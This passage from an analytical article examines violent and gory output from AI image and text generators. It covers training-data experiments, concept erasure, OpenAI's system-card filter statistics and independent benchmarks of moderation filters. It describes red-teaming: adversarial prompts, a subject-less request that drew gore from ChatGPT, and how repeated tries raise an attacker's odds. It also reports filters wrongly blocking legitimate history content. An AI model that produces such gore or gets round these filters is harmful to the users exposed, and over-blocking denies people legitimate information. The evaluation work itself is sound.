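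Schramowski and colleagues also chose the prompts partly for the pictures they had already produced. They searched a gallery of AI pictures for 26 words and phrases describing inappropriate content and kept the prompts that had produced the top matches. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 14% of acceptable pictures in the violence category. If they missed no inappropriate pictures, the true rate was closer to a third than to 43%. I2P is good evidence that filtering prompts only for bad words will miss most requests for violent pictures, but it is poor evidence about requests that don't ask for violence.

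A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing, though it concerns nudity. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion a neutral two-word phrase about the bodies of people from each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The researchers had already found that, of the training images closest to each phrase, an average of 22% were explicit, compared with 90% for Japan. The phrases did not specify a context, and the generator supplied whatever was common in its data. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) still uses these phrases as a test because they reliably produce nude pictures.

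Many recent tests use prompts that explicitly request violence, so they provide little evidence about how often models produce it unrequested. For example, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rewrote news captions into prompts for violence and other harmful content.

### Changing the prompt and the data separately

Mindgard blames training data for violent output, arguing that a company that trains a model on offensive pictures can't expect guardrails to keep them from resurfacing. Comparing ChatGPT with Grok can't test this claim, because the two products differ in many ways besides their training data.

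To test this properly, researchers would train the same generator twice, once with violent images and once without. With every filter switched off, they would give both versions the same neutral requests, then repeat those requests with a hint of violence added. They would generate many pictures from each combination and have people judge them without knowing which version made them. Removing the violent images would make no difference if only the prompt mattered, and neither would adding the hint if only the training data mattered.

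Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used a design close to this one. They started with 7.94 million images, of which an automatic classifier judged 1.2% unsafe, and trained the same generator on versions of the set with different shares of unsafe images. They repeated unsafe images to raise the share above 1.2%. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts chosen to elicit nine kinds of unsafe content, including violence. The table shows how often the classifier judged the output unsafe.

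| Unsafe share of training images | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

On safe prompts, the training data made no measurable difference. The rate of unsafe images was about 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier error. On adversarial prompts, unsafe images in the training set raised the rate by up to 11 percentage points, and most of that increase had appeared by the time they made up 5% of the set. But the prompt mattered more than the data, since even the model trained on no unsafe images produced them for 18.3% of adversarial prompts.

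These results support the critics more than Mindgard. A generator trained on violent images doesn't produce them when people ask for a picture of a dog. But the training data does make the output worse when a prompt pushes in that direction, as the photograph example would predict. The exact levels are uncertain, since four classifiers gave overall rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the cleanest model. With all four, however, the rate rose with the share of unsafe images in the training data.

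Friedrich and colleagues' counts also suggest that models produce some violence that the prompt did not directly request. In a sample of 4,000 prompts for the cleanest model, 609 produced unsafe pictures, and 129 of those came from the violence prompts. About 30% of unsafe pictures in the full test were violent, and the same share of the 609 would be about 183. At least about 50 violent pictures therefore seem to have come from prompts about other subjects, such as weapons or self-harm. Those subjects are close to violence, but a user who requests a picture of a gun, for example, has not directly requested a picture of an injury.

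None of this directly tests the ChatGPT case. A request to restore a missing picture is neither clearly safe nor a clear request for violence, and ChatGPT puts a language model between the user and the image generator. OpenAI could test this case by sending vague requests, with and without a hint, through the whole product many times. It would need to save the language model's messages and the pictures from before and after the output filter. It could then measure how much of the gore came from the user's wording, how much the language model added, and how much the filter missed.

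### Removing violent images before training

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to filter the most explicit content, including graphic violence, out of the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers at first left such images in. For version 2.0 they filtered out sexual material, and Schramowski and colleagues found that this reduced the nudity problem but did not eliminate it.

Filtering may work less well for violence than for nudity. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the 1.2% of unsafe images from their original training set, the share of generated pictures containing nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. The share containing violence fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, the share containing violence was 7.1%, so the data clearly has some effect on violence. A generator trained without nudity has no examples of a naked body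 to draw on, but it can still make a violent scene by combining people, knives and red paint. Gore may be more like nudity, since an open wound is hard to generate without examples, but the category "violence, harm or cruelty" is too broad to show whether it is.

Some of the remaining unsafe pictures might come from unsafe training images that the classifier had missed. To check, Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter set from images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but the model trained on the rest still produced unsafe pictures for 13.6% of the 10,000 prompts, down from 16.6%. When they replaced their training images, which other AI generators had made, with filtered photographs from the web, the rate rose to 23.1%. The most likely explanation is that the generator combines harmless things it has learned into harmful pictures, as at least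 one online critic of Mindgard had predicted. Real generators are more complicated than the one in the photograph example, which would never draw a violent picture if its training data held none.

Chance strongly affects which prompts produce unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts through the cleanest model 16 times each, with different starting noise. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and 40% did only some of the time. A company that tries each prompt once will miss many in that last group, and it can't fix the problem by blocking a list of known bad prompts.

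Filtering out the unsafe images barely changed picture quality or how well pictures matched their captions. But Friedrich and colleagues measured this mainly on captions of everyday photographs, which would hardly show whether a model had become worse at drawing a field hospital or a first-aid leaflet. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe images, because a generator that has learned nothing about violence can't recognise it and steer away from it.

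Incomplete filtering can also help. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of one million and a set of about eight million. The overall unsafe rate was 26.2% for the smaller set and 20.6% for the larger. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number, so a company that finds only some of the violent images should still benefit.

This benefit is easily lost, however. Companies usually train a finished generator further to make its pictures more attractive, a step called fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe rate of the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost as high as that of the most contaminated model before fine-tuning (26.4%). They suggest that fine-tuning made the model better at producing images in general, including unsafe ones. The same process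 may explain why the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026.

### Removing violence from a trained model

A company that has already trained its generator can try concept erasure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it stops drawing a particular thing. This is far cheaper than retraining on filtered data. But the model has already learned from the violent images, and the adjustment may hide what it learned without removing it.

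Friedrich and colleagues tested a related method, which changes an image generator's text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. They compared a standard encoder called CLIP with SafeCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained to unlearn unsafe meanings. With filtered training images, SafeCLIP cut the unsafe rate from 14.7% to 9.6% and hardly changed picture quality. On a smaller set of prompts, a short round of fine-tuning on safe images raised the SafeCLIP model's rate from 9.2% to 18.6%, still below the 24.5% of a fine-tuned model with the team's usual encoder. These rates cover all kinds of unsafe content, not only violence. Friedrich and colleagues also had to choose the encoder before they trained the generator, so SafeCLIP isn't a way to fix a generator that is already trained.

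They also tried a simpler fix. They averaged the encoder's numbers for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed it from every prompt. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. The fix should have lowered the rate if the encoder represented unsafe content along a single direction.

Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues' own method, leaves the model's numbers alone and steers each picture while the generator is drawing it. The formula becomes

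ε = ε₀ + s(ε₁ − ε₀ − γ)

The new term γ (gamma) represents the pull towards a written list of unwanted things, such as violence, blood and cruelty. The generator subtracts this pull wherever the picture is drifting towards the list. On the violence prompts in I2P, the weakest setting reduced the share of pictures flagged from 43% to 36%, and the strongest reduced it to 14%. The false alarm rate is also about 14%, so the true rate of unwanted pictures at the strongest setting could have been very low.

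According to Schramowski and colleagues, the weakest setting usually removes superficial blood splatters, while severe injuries need a stronger one. Image quality got somewhat worse by a standard measure as the strength increased, although people who compared the steered pictures with the originals slightly preferred the steered ones. The strongest setting also changed the pictures more, which could be a nuisance for anyone with a legitimate reason to show blood.

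A company that runs the generator on its own computers can keep this kind of steering switched on, but people who download an open model can turn it off. Schramowski and colleagues found that one website running Stable Diffusion was already showing pictures that the model's standard output filter would have blocked. Changes to the training data or to the model itself are harder to undo, so Friedrich and colleagues consider them the more durable protection for open models.

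Much of the research on these repairs has focused on nudity and old generators. *The Illusion of High Utility*, published in July 2026, still compares its method with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and most of its example prompts are sexual. Such results are weak evidence of whether anyone could erase gore from the much more capable generators behind ChatGPT and Grok.

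## Developers' own tests of their filters

OpenAI tests its image and video generators with their filters attached and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. It collects prompts expected to produce forbidden content, runs them, and has an AI model grade the outputs. OpenAI can measure things that outsiders like Mindgard can't, such as how many violating pictures the filters would have stopped. But it chooses the prompts, the grader and the figures to publish, so the tests aren't independent.

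### Sora 2's weakest category

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters using thousands of hostile prompts from red-teaming. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to carry out any request, to produce plenty of forbidden videos for the filters to catch. It graded the videos, then ran Sora's production filters on them.

The filters blocked 95.10% of the videos that broke the rules on violence and gore, and let through 97.00% of the acceptable ones. They blocked a smaller share of violating videos in this category than in any of the other five. The next lowest was political persuasion, at 95.52%.

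Low recall can mean that a company set a high threshold to avoid wrongful blocks. The developer seems to have made the opposite choice for self-harm, where the filters caught 99.70% of violating videos but wrongly blocked 5.4% of acceptable ones, the worst false-positive rate in the test. A high threshold can't fully explain the low recall for violence, though, because on extremism and hate the filters caught more of the violating videos (96.82%) and wrongly blocked fewer of the acceptable ones (0.89%). Forbidden violence is probably harder to tell apart from acceptable violence.

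Violating requests are rare in normal use, so even a filter with a 3% false-positive rate could block far more acceptable requests than violating ones. The rate in normal use is probably much lower, because testers usually choose borderline cases as their acceptable examples, such as stage fights and surgery, while most people's requests are clearly acceptable. OpenAI doesn't describe the acceptable videos in its test, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

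### Do two filters miss the same pictures?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) shows how much each filter contributes. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and generated one picture from each. A grading model judged every picture ten times, and its consensus was that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter would have blocked each of those requests and whether the output filter would have blocked each picture.

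OpenAI did the same for "thinking mode", in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images in the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. The figures combine all categories of forbidden content, including violence and sex.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
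| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Output filter caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one filter caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the output filter missed 12.7% of violating pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If the two made their mistakes independently, the share that both missed would be

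0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

or 2.9%, about 20 pictures. Both filters actually missed 27 pictures, or 3.9%. The overlap is real but modest. In the worst case, the prompt filter would have missed all 87 pictures that got past the output filter, and it caught 60 of them.

The other filter caught 69% of the violating pictures that the output filter missed and 78% of those that the output filter caught. Some requests are presumably hard for both filters, for example because the violence is borderline. The gap could also be due to chance, since two independent filters would differ from the prediction by this much about one time in 20. In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts that both filters would miss 12.0% of violating pictures, close to the 12.5% they did miss.

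The output filter alone would have let through 87 pictures, and adding the prompt filter cut that number by more than two-thirds. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either filter, so it is unknown how many more requests were wrongly blocked as a result.

### Fewer violating pictures, but harder ones to catch

In thinking mode, the filters missed 12.5% of violating pictures, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. Hostile prompts still led to a safe outcome slightly more often in thinking mode (99.2% against 99.1%). This is possible because OpenAI counts an outcome as safe if the picture was acceptable or a filter caught it.

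Both results hold because the failure rate is a product of two numbers:

share of prompts that give a violating picture × share of those pictures that the filters miss

In standard mode, the model drew violating pictures 22.0% of the time and the filters missed 3.9% of them, so a violating picture got through about 0.87% of the time. In thinking mode, the model drew them 6.7% of the time and the filters missed 12.5%, so one got through about 0.84% of the time. The filters' higher miss rate almost cancelled out the drop in violating pictures.

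OpenAI says the thinking model produced fewer violating pictures because it was trained in safe completion, so it turns a hostile request into an acceptable one before drawing. That training probably also caused the fall in recall. The model can easily recognise and soften a request that openly demands a mutilated body, but the filters would also have caught such a request easily. The violating pictures that remain come mostly from requests whose harm is harder to see.

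The prompt filter's results fit this account. Its recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the output filter's fell only from 87.3% to 76.9%. The output filter can examine the picture, but the model and the prompt filter both work from the words of the request, so the same wording is likely to fool both.

For every 10,000 hostile prompts, standard mode produces about 2,200 violating pictures, of which the filters miss 87. Thinking mode produces about 670, of which the filters miss 84. Thinking mode therefore produces about 1,530 fewer violating pictures, but only three fewer reach the user. If the filters had kept their standard mode recall of 96.1% in thinking mode, they would have missed about 26.

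In this test, the filters did more than thinking mode to reduce violating pictures, which bears on the argument that safety built into a model is worth more than a filter added afterwards. The filters cut the rate of violating pictures in standard mode from 22.0% to 0.87%, whereas switching to thinking mode without filters would have cut it only to 6.7%. With the filters running, thinking mode made no measurable difference to what users would have seen.

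This comparison has limits. With only 27 and 58 failures, the true rates could be a few tenths of a percentage point higher or lower than measured. Thinking mode also differs from standard mode in more than its safety training. And the standard model already has some built-in safety, since it produced an acceptable picture for 78% of the hostile prompts.

Built-in safety also has benefits that the failure rate doesn't measure. When the model softens a request instead of a filter blocking it, the user still gets a usable picture. If the filters failed completely, thinking mode would show a violating picture for about one hostile prompt in 15, compared with more than one in five for standard mode. That difference matters to a company that wants protection against a broken filter, even if it hardly shows while the filters work.

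### Violence and gore in Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI released two image models, Sunburst and Flare, under the name Images 2.5, and this time reported its results for violence separately. It ran the same hostile prompts on both models and on Images 2.0. The table gives the results for violence and gore.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
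| Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and Images 2.0 in how often they showed violating pictures, for violence or any other category. Sunburst's failure rate is a third of the other two models' rates, but the percentages fit a set of 467 prompts, in which case Sunburst would have failed three times and the others nine times each.

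OpenAI used a McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would explain. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed on, the outcomes would have differed on six prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. Chance alone would make all six favour the same model about 3% of the time, so the difference would have counted as significant. The actual difference was not significant, so Sunburst must have failed on at least one violent prompt that Images 2.0 handled safely, though the newer model was probably still better overall.

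The non-significant result on 467 prompts is weak evidence either way, because Sunburst's true failure rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.9%. It may be several times safer than Images 2.0 or no safer at all. The extremism results are even weaker evidence. OpenAI reports no violating pictures from either new model, but its reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A model that failed 5% of the time would still pass all 39 about one time in seven.

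Flare showed the same pattern as thinking mode. It drew safe pictures for more of the violent prompts than Images 2.0 did, a statistically significant difference. The filters therefore had less to block, but the number of violating pictures shown stayed at nine.

Filters also play a smaller part in stopping violence than in stopping sexual content. Sunburst drew a safe picture for 83.1% of the violent prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The filters blocked nearly all the other sexual prompts, and only 0.52% of all sexual prompts led to a violating picture on the screen. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a violating picture, the filters' recall with Images 2.0 was about 98% for sexual content and about 90% for violence. With Sunburst, it was over 99% and about 96%. OpenAI's filters therefore seem worse at recognising violence, and the two categories have similar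 failure rates only because the model doesn't draw a violating picture for most violent prompts.

Images 2.0's failure rate across all categories rose from 0.87% in its own card in April to 1.64% in the newer card in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which could come from different prompts, a different grader or later changes to the product. This difference is larger than the one between Images 2.0 and Sunburst in the September test, so comparing failure rates from different cards is close to useless.

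### Gore in chatbot text

OpenAI also tests its language models for gore, in this case with the filters switched off. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the chatbot models OpenAI released that August, gives the share of answers that did not break the rules. The prompts resemble difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models were handling badly. Every model in the report did worst on gore out of the eight categories.

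| Model | Gore | Next-worst category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.812 | 0.846 (self-harm) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.604 | 0.829 (sexual content involving minors) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.797 | 0.875 (self-harm) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.827 | 0.937 (self-harm) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.765 | 0.906 (extremism) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.865 | 0.925 (extremism) |

Nearly a quarter of Sol's answers to these prompts contained gore that OpenAI's rules forbid. Sol did worse than the model it replaced, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI lists gore and sexual content as the two categories where the difference was more than chance. OpenAI says it added a protective layer outside the model to stop graphic erotica from reaching users, but for gore it mentions extra protection only for users it believes to be under 18.

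That may be deliberate. OpenAI has said it wants to allow adults more gore in suitable settings, and gory text upsets fewer people than gory photographs. It may also have filters for gory text that it doesn't mention in that passage. But the scores show that refusal training for gore is unstable. GPT-5.5 Instant did far worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, two updates raised its score, and its successor scored lower again. A company that relied on refusal training alone would have to expect its protection against gore to change with every release.

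In the separate tests for teenagers, Sol scored 0.872 on gore and Luna scored 0.867, and neither differed significantly from the GPT-5.5 models. OpenAI applies stricter standards to teenagers and used a different set of prompts, so these scores don't show that teenagers see less gore than adults.

OpenAI's next major model seems to have done somewhat better than Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on par with or better than Sol's in all its safety evaluations, and better results on gore in the tests for teenage users. Sol's results on gore were weak for adults, so matching them would still be a weak result.

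### Fifty tries and four billion pictures

Even Sunburst, the better model, offers only moderate protection against a user who keeps trying. Its failure rate of 0.64% is for a single hostile prompt. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of getting at least one gory picture is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)⁵⁰, or about 27%. At Flare's failure rate of 1.93%, the chance is about 62%.

The calculation assumes that each try uses a new prompt about as hard for the product to handle as those in OpenAI's test. Repeating a single prompt could give a very different result. If three of the 467 prompts always got past the product's safeguards and the other 464 never did, someone who picked one at random and sent it 50 times would have only a 0.64% chance of success, while someone who sent 50 different prompts would have a chance of nearly 30%. If the second person succeeded, they would also have a prompt that worked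 every time and could share it. Real generators fall somewhere between this case and one where every try has the same chance of success.

OpenAI already uses a measure like this for its language models. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, an automated attacker makes multiple attempts at a harmful request, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The image cards for 2.0 and 2.5 contain only the average over single prompts, which makes the results look better.

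Scale has a similar effect even if nobody tries twice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attempt to get graphic violence:

4,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.0064 = 256

About 256 violating pictures would reach users each week at Sunburst's rate, and 772 at Flare's.

The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and the result is proportional to it. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the weekly total at Sunburst's rate would be 25,600. The calculation also assumes that each image is one request and that real attempts are as hard to handle as the test prompts, though many would be cruder and easier to block. It uses the rates for Images 2.5, but the service now runs Images 2.6, which has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

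The calculation is still useful for judging news stories. If only 256 of 4 billion pictures a week were failures, or about one in 16 million, nearly all users would never see one, but journalists would have a steady supply of horrible pictures to write about. The number of failures also grows with use. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the weekly total at more than 3 billion, so if the mix of requests stayed the same, OpenAI would have had to cut its failure rate by up to a quarter in two months to keep the number of failures constant.

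### What a fixed test can miss

All these results come from prompts that OpenAI had thought of or collected. A few weeks after the Images 2.0 card appeared, Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce gory pictures with a request that named no subject. OpenAI designed its test prompts to produce violating pictures, so they may not have included a request like that. A filter can score very well on thousands of known requests and still fail badly on a new kind.

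OpenAI also says that its figures don't represent normal use. To measure how often ordinary people see violence they didn't ask for, it would need to grade the pictures users received from a random sample of real requests. The sample would have to be very large because violating pictures should be rare, but OpenAI has half a billion new images a day to draw from.

A test built from old failures also tends to make the newest model look better than it is. Suppose a company collects 100 prompts on which its current model failed, then tries them on a new model that is equally bad overall but fails on partly different prompts. The new model will look like an improvement. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says the older models' low scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks are expected, because it designed the prompts to beat earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar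 attacks, it took half of the prompts from an attacking model whose prompts it had kept out of training. If the same bias affected the August text tests, it should have helped Sol, which makes Sol's drop on gore harder to dismiss.

Fixed tests can also raise false alarms. In August, Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tested the model with real users. OpenAI said it was still investigating why the results differed.

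OpenAI counts a picture as violating only if its grading model does, so any violating picture that the grader passes is left out of the statistics. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the grader passed 2,427 pictures. If it was wrong about 1% of them, and the filters would also have let those 24 through, the true number of failures was 51 instead of 27, and recall was about 93% instead of 96.1%. The count of 27 could also be too high, since the grader may have marked some acceptable pictures as violating.

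Judging each picture ten times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the grader misapplies the rule, because it will probably make the same mistake every time. The output filter is also an AI model that OpenAI trained to apply the same policies. If both models classify a realistic corpse as acceptable in a picture that looks vaguely historical, the filter will let the picture through and the grader will record a safe outcome. OpenAI could estimate how common such errors are by having people grade a few hundred of the pictures without seeing the grader's verdicts. The Images 2.0 card reports no such comparison, and the Images 2.5 card says only that the automatic labels may contain errors.

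The Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cards also don't report how often the filters block harmless requests, such as a history teacher's request for a picture of a field hospital. A product that refused every request would produce no violating pictures and so get a perfect score on OpenAI's main measure. For Sora 2, OpenAI did report wrongful blocks, alongside the filters' 95.10% recall.

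## Independent tests on violent text and images

Stable Diffusion, the downloadable image generator, came with an output filter, but its developers barely documented what the filter was meant to block. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targeted sexual content but did not check for violence or gore, so no choice of threshold would have helped. People who left the filter on could easily have assumed that it covered gore. Rando and colleagues urged developers to publish how their filters work.

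Several filters now score images for violence, including OpenAI's free moderation model, Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, and ShieldGemma, a Google filter that anyone can download. But *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) still described ChatGPT as stricter about sexual content than about violence. The paper attributed this difference to a culture in which films and war epics make violence look normal.

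Outsiders can test the filters that companies offer to developers because they can rent or download them. They can't directly test the filters inside ChatGPT or Grok, where a user sees only whether a picture arrives. Most independent test results therefore cover developer filters, which may be better or worse than the ones the same companies use themselves.

### Violent pictures from news captions

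*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, published in 2026 by Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos of a research centre in Greece, tested three such tools. The researchers had a language model rewrite captions of real news photographs into five kinds of harmful prompt, including gore and self-harm. They gave the rewritten prompts and the original captions to five downloadable generators, with all external filters off. The prompts were blunt, and the researchers did not adjust them to get past any particular filter.

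Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, and each picture got at least four ratings. On their four-point scale, a "mild" picture only hinted at violence, a "moderate" one clearly showed it, and an "extreme" one was graphic enough to be very likely to distress a viewer. They found violence in 89.2% of the pictures from gore prompts and rated 46.8% of them extreme. Only one of the 250 pictures from the original captions was violent.

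The researchers then ran the three filters on the same pictures with a threshold of 0.5. About 516 pictures contained some violence, according to the human ratings. The table's first column includes all of them, and the second excludes the mildly violent ones. The third gives each filter's precision, the share of the pictures it flagged as violent that really were.

| Filter | Recall, any violence | Recall, moderate or extreme | Precision, any violence |
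|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 68.6% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 63.4% | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 37.2% | 40.6% | 59.3% |

Even OpenAI's tool, the best of the three, missed about 160 violent pictures. Roughly 95 of those were moderate or extreme, so borderline cases explain less than half of the misses. The study gives no separate recall for the roughly 174 extreme pictures, its closest category to gore. The tool's recall on them could be anywhere from 45%, if all 95 of the clearer misses were extreme, to 100%, if all 95 were moderate. It is probably closer to 100%, because bloodier pictures should get higher scores.

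OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged about 25 of the 984 non-violent pictures, or 2.5%, while ShieldGemma wrongly flagged about 13%. On a much larger set of pictures made from the original captions, OpenAI's tool flagged between 0.1% and 0.8% as violent, depending on the generator, and Amazon's flagged between 1.4% and 2.3%. These rates are reassuring for people who illustrate ordinary news, but they are weaker evidence about war reporting, since almost none of the captions led to a violent picture.

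Some of OpenAI's misses result from where the threshold is set. Given a random violent picture and a random non-violent one, OpenAI's tool scores the violent one higher about 94% of the time. A developer could therefore catch more violence by lowering the threshold below 0.5, but this would also block more non-violent pictures. For Amazon's tool the figure is 81%, so the same improvement would probably block even more non-violent pictures.

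The raters also found violence in 71.9% of the pictures produced from self-harm prompts, about twice the share in which they saw self-harm (34.5%). In the full set, OpenAI's tool flagged 45.7% to 73.2% of the pictures from these prompts as violent, depending on the generator, but no more than 12.7% as self-harm. Checking only the self-harm score would have let nearly all of these pictures through, while also checking the violence score would have stopped about half of them or more.

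OpenAI's tool flagged 76.8% of the pictures that a generator called Juggernaut-XL made from gore prompts, but only 33.2% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The gap is hard to explain, because people found violence in 98% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures they rated, and Amazon's tool flagged 76.6% of that generator's output.

Style may be part of the reason. Raters thought that only 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's harmful pictures were clearly realistic. OpenAI's tool did even worse on gore from AbsoluteReality, flagging 19.6%, and raters found three quarters of that generator's harmful pictures unrealistic. But the tool flagged most of Juggernaut-XL's gore, even though few of that generator's harmful pictures looked clearly realistic either. The published figures may also contain a mistake, because the study's text describes the two tools as agreeing on which generators were worst, but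 they don't agree in these figures.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that filters struggle with generated pictures because companies trained the filters mainly on photographs. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. To do so, they would have needed to run the same filters on real photographs of comparable violence and see whether recall rose.

In this test, OpenAI's free tool caught only 30.4% of the sexual pictures, less than half its rate for violent ones. OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's image generator showed the reverse, with the filters seeming to stop a larger share of sexual pictures than of violent ones. The free tool is therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT's filtering, where OpenAI seems to use stronger filters or stricter thresholds.

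### Advice on hurting people

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 text filters from 17 developers. Some were small programs built for the job, and others were general language models that the researchers asked whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers sells filters. They tested prompt filters on 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, and output filters on 100 harmful exchanges, each a request with an answer, in ten of those categories. A language model without safety training wrote the answers.

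The category nearest to violence is Physical Harm, which Waibl and colleagues define as "Violence, weapons, and bodily harm instructions". A typical item asks how to injure someone. Instructions for an assault needn't mention blood, and a war novel can describe a mutilated body without teaching the reader anything dangerous. A filter could be excellent at catching harmful instructions but poor at catching gory descriptions, so these results are only indirect evidence about gore.

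The table gives recall for Physical Harm, along with the false-positive rate on 300 harmless items.

| Filter | Recall, requests | Recall, exchanges | False positives, requests | False positives, exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 97.0% | 98.0% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 95.0% | 93.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
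| Llama Guard 4 | 87.0% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.2% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top few filters scored too close together to rank. The category has only 100 items, so a measured recall of 98% could mean a true value anywhere from 93% to 99%. The larger gaps are real, though. ShieldGemma missed nearly half the requests, and Lakera Guard caught almost everything but wrongly flagged one harmless request in five.

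Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 68.2% of the harmful requests but 97.0% of the exchanges. A question about injuries can come from a novelist or a worried parent, but an answer full of instructions is less ambiguous. Across all the filters, average recall for Physical Harm was 90.1% on requests and 95.3% on exchanges. These results favour output filters for text, provided the product withholds the answer until the filter has finished. The wait can be short. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per exchange on the researchers' own hardware, while GPT-5.2, which they had to access over the internet, took 1.12 seconds.

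Physical Harm was one of the easiest categories in this test, but violence and gore had the lowest recall of any category in OpenAI's test of Sora 2. The difference probably comes from the choice of items. Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline content, and requests for instructions on breaking someone's bones are rarely innocent. Most of the difficulty in filtering gory pictures comes from borderline cases. The harmless items were also easy, since they were everyday requests on ordinary subjects, so a filter that blocked every mention of a wound could still have had a false-positive rate close to zero.

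The origin of the test material can also distort a score. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored far above the other filters, with a recall of about 97% across all categories. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because they had generated some of the harmful requests with an altered Mistral model. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase those requests, the Mistral filter's recall fell to 94%, and no other filter's score changed much. The filter was apparently responding to writing style as well as harm. A company that tests its filter on text from its own models could inflate its results in the same way.

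Users' typing errors can also lower a filter's score, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Tan and colleagues, who built the Singapore government's filter, took a set of local English texts and added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of capitalisation, similar to errors real users often make. On a scale that combines recall and precision, where 100 is perfect, OpenAI's moderation model fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while their own filter fell from 87.1 to 85.6. The texts covered many kinds of harm, so the effect on violence alone could be larger or smaller.

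### Blocking history, therapy and television

A fair test of wrongful blocking needs material that mentions violence for good reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) used 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as policing, religion and war. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2.4% of them, about 75 pages, and 81.5% of the flags were for violence.

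The flagged pages included a biography describing the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, an account of human rights abuses in Turkmenistan, and descriptions of police dramas. Chinese history and politics had the highest rate of any subject, at 5.2%. The flagged pages on that subject included some about peasant rebellions and the one-child policy. A chatbot that blocked everything the model flagged would wrongly block pages more often on the subjects where people most need a plain account of violence.

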